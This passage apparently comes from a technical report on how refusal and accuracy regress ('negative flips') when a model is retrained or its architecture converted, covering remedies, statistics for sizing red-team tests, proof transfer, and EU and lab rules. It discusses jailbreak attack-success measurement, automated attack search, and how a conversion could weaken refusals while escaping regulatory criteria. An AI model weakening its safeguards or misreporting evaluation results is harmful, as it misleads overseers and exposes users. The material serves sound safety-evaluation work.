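where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates. In the refusal example, the expected rate is $0.97 \times 0.03$, or 2.91%, so the relative rate is 69%. The new model's failures are therefore closer to unrelated (100%) than to a copy of the old model's (0%).

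### Flips after a change of architecture

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet when they replaced the image classifier ResNet-18 with another. The first row of the table is a control, in which they retrained ResNet-18 from new random weights. The last two columns show the effect of their remedy, focal distillation.

| New network | Error, old to new | Negative flips | Relative rate | Flips with remedy | New error with remedy |
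|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 again | 30.2% to 30.3% | 6.4% | 30% | 2.5% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.2% to 25.9% | 4.9% | 27% | 2.9% | 26.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.2% to 22.9% | 4.0% | 25% | 2.5% | 23.5% |

Retraining the same network from scratch caused more flips than changing the architecture did. Most of the difference is because the larger networks make fewer errors, but their relative flip rates were also slightly lower. In this experiment, flips seem to come from retraining, and changing the architecture did not visibly add to them. All three networks are convolutional, so this may not hold when a recurrent layer replaces attention.

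Focal distillation trains the new network on the correct labels and also on the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old network classified correctly. The added loss is

$$\sum_i (\alpha + \beta c_i)\, D_i ,$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between the two networks' outputs on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, an image that the old network got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

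Giving the old network's mistakes a smaller but nonzero weight worked best. In the control setting, matching logits only on images the old network got right left 5.3% negative flips, matching on all images equally left 3.9%, and the six-to-one weighting left 2.4%. Weighting the correctly classified images too heavily, with $\beta = 20$, gave 6.9% negative flips and raised the error to 33.6%. An engineer could adapt the method to refusal by giving extra weight to prompts that the old model refuses, but Yan and colleagues tested only image labels.

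The flip rate fell further, to 1.6%, when a group of 16 ResNet-18 networks was replaced with a group of 16 ResNet-50 networks and the outputs were averaged within each group. However, running 16 networks for every answer takes too much compute for most uses.

Some remedies for negative flips work only if the architecture stays the same. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) retrained a text classifier from its old weights, then averaged the old and new weights. Averaging cut negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the gain in accuracy. After an architecture conversion, an engineer could average at most the layers it kept.

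### Flips in language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied how an application changes when its developer moves to a newer base model. They trained adapters for the same task on old and new versions of Llama, Vicuna and Phi, then compared the answers. On HellaSwag, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all items were negative flips, meaning the old model answered them correctly and the new one did not.

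The proposed remedy is a further round of adapter training. At each token, the adapter learns from the new task model if the adapter's own prediction is correct and from the old task model if it is wrong. For the Llama update, this reduced negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1%, the reported 40% reduction. But accuracy also rose to 79.5%, which would have reduced flips to about 7.8% if they had fallen in proportion to errors. More than half of the improvement therefore came from making fewer errors overall. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, which raised accuracy by 8 points, the adapter slightly increased negative flips.

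If the old model is wrong at the same token, the adapter learns its mistake. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the method could also carry over the old model's biases, but they did not test this. They excluded updates that change the tokenizer. Their updates varied the training data, model size and text length, and all the models were transformers.

Safety training can cause negative flips. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after preference training and counted a flip whenever a judge rated the new answer below the old one. After training, one model avoided directly answering "What are the toughest questions in the world?", which it had previously answered well. A tester who counts only lost refusals would miss this kind of flip.

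With DPO, their method adds a penalty when training makes a preferred answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ noticeably less probable than it was before:

$$\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon .$$

The penalty then pushes the probability of $y$ back up. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, GPT-4 Turbo judged 53.6% of answers worse after DPO and 28.0% worse when the penalty was added. Preference training on a general dataset lowered a Mistral model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 5.5%, and the penalty raised it only to 24.7%.

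Zhu and colleagues kept the same architecture throughout, so their experiments do not show how well the condition would work when the architecture changes. A developer could still compute it for two different architectures, because it requires only the probability that each model gives to a whole answer.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

A tester can find flips in a stored test set by running both models. Flips are harder to find in live requests, because the operator doesn't know the right answers and wants to avoid running both models every time. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that identify the requests most likely to become negative flips. Their main comparison covered five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, tested on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

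The best signal depended on the type of task. On multiple-choice questions, the most useful signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer. On programming and harder mathematics, adding a comparison of the probabilities the two models gave to the new model's answer helped more often. Combining several such comparisons rarely improved on the best one.

The new model's confidence was also a weak guide to flips across all MMLU-Pro questions, which is the situation an operator faces. The AUROC there was only 0.59 to 0.63, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. A likely reason for the difference is that the new model is also unsure about questions that both models get wrong.

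Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one of their three examples, Gemma on programming problems, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two examples, choosing requests with the signals that compare the two models gave no gain, because sending requests back also lost answers that only the new model got right. The method requires the operator to keep the old model running.

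All of these models are transformers, and none of the test items requires a refusal. One signal, the distance between the two models' internal activations, can be computed only when those activations have the same width, so it would be unavailable for many changes of architecture.

### How many prompts a test needs

Models usually sample their answers, so the results on some prompts flip even if nothing has changed. If a model refuses each prompt 95% of the time, two independent runs of it will show a negative flip on $0.95 \times 0.05$, or 4.75%, of the prompts on average. The tester should run the old model twice and compare the new model's flips with that baseline, or sample several answers to each prompt. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by always choosing the most likely token, but this can miss unsafe answers that appear only when the model samples.

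To find out whether attack success has changed on average, the tester needs only the prompts on which the models differ. Let $b$ be the number of negative flips and $c$ the number of flips in the other direction. If the replacement made no difference on average, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

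when $b$ and $c$ differ. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It assumes one result per prompt from each model, and prompts that are independent of one another.

If the earlier example still had 20 negative flips but only 6 requests flipped the other way, the new model would answer 44 harmful requests and the old one 30. The paired test gives $p = 0.009$, which is strong evidence of a change. An unpaired test, which treats the two counts as if they came from separate sets of prompts, gives a $p$ of about 0.10, and many testers would conclude that the difference could be chance.

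In the original example, with 20 flips each way, the paired test finds no difference at all. This doesn't prove that safety is unchanged. The 95% interval for the change in attack success is about

$$0 \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = \pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40}}{1000},$$

or 1.2 percentage points either way. An operator who can accept an increase of at most half a point needs more prompts. The test also says nothing about which requests flipped, so someone still has to read all 20 of the newly answered ones.

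A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model produces no failures on 300 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

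The trials have to be independent and resemble the requests the operator cares about. If a tester makes 300 prompts by rewording 30 requests ten times each, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test in effect has only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. A random sample of ordinary harmful requests also provides little evidence about how the model would respond to an attacker who searches for prompts that work.

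### Attacks chosen for the old model

Testers often reuse attacks that succeeded against the old model, but these can only show where the new model has improved. In the earlier example, the old model answered 30 harmful requests. If the tester keeps only those 30, the new model answers 10 of them, and attack success appears to fall from 100% to 33%. The tester has left out the 20 negative flips, which are requests that the new model answers and the old model didn't. On the full set of 1,000 requests, both models fail 3% of the time.

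Attacks made by automated search have the same bias. The search adjusts a prompt until it exploits a weakness in one model, and the new model may lack that weakness but have others. Some weaknesses come with the new design, such as the diffusion model Dream's vulnerability to gap-filling attacks. The tester should run a new search against the new model, with at least as many attempts as were made against the old one, and report the results separately from those on the shared prompts.

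The tester also has to measure attack success, over-refusal and task performance on the same two models, with the same settings. Conversion recipes have several training stages, and each can change all three results. Suppose a converted model has 4% attack success and 30% over-refusal after distillation, and 20% attack success and 5% over-refusal after further instruction training. A developer who reported 4% attack success and 5% over-refusal would mislead readers, because neither version has both.

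### Whether a formal proof still holds

For some neural networks, engineers want a proof instead of tests on a sample of inputs. A verifier might prove, for example, that changing the brightness of an image's pixels by up to 1% can't change the label the network gives it. It usually does this layer by layer, calculating bounds that contain every activation the altered images could produce. The bounds depend on the weights, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to another network.

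Part of the old proof may be reusable if the later layers stay the same. Suppose the old proof shows that the later layers give a safe output whenever the replaced layer's output is between 0 and 5. If the verifier can show that the new layer's output always stays between 0 and 4.8, the proof for the later layers still holds. If the new layer's output can reach 6, the engineer needs a new proof for the later layers, even though the network may still be safe. This argument works for any kind of new layer if the verifier can bound its output. That may be hard for a recurrent layer, because errors in the bounds can build up with every token.

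In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), Ugare, Singh and Misailovic reused intermediate bounds from the proof of one network to speed up proofs for compressed copies of it. The copies had the same layers but fewer or less precise weights, so reusing the proof was much easier than moving it to a new architecture would be. The verifier still had to check each copy.

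A proof can also carry over if the two networks' outputs are close enough. Suppose the old proof shows that the score for the correct label always exceeds every other score by at least $m$, and each of the new network's scores differs from the old one's by at most $\varepsilon$. The correct score can fall by $\varepsilon$ and a rival can rise by $\varepsilon$, so the new lead is at least

$$m - 2\varepsilon .$$

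With $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the lead is at least 0.4, so the label stays correct. The limit $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every input that the proof covers. The proof seems well suited to a distilled student, because training brings the student's scores close to the teacher's, but a low average distillation loss does not establish that the limit holds for every input.

None of this helps with refusal yet, because harmful text has no formal definition. The same problem rules out a drone-style filter for language models.

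### What the rules require after a replacement

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the system's main network would probably qualify if the provider had not planned for it.

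The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Conversions use far less. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 billion tokens, while Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so the conversion used roughly 0.1% as much text. Even if running the teacher tripled the computation per token, the total would be far below a third of the original's.

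A company could therefore replace most of a model's attention layers, weaken its refusals and still not count as the provider of a new model under this criterion. If it did count, its duties would cover only the modification, unless the original was one of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. A student trained from random weights is easier to classify, because its developer has built a new model.

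The companies' frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. A distilled model that keeps its teacher's abilities but no longer refuses harmful requests would not obviously meet that condition.

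OpenAI can also reassess a model that it hasn't replaced. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had placed the company's Astra model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dates from 2023, and the changes include closer monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. The rule for updated and distilled models may therefore change too.

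Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective computation in risk-relevant areas had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or if six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A conversion that preserved capabilities and used little computation would not have met the first condition.

The company has since revised the policy and now publishes reports that assess several models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Its evidence includes experience with earlier Anthropic models and an alignment assessment of the covered models. If Anthropic changed the architecture, the experience with earlier models would be weaker evidence, and the case would depend more on tests of the new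 model.
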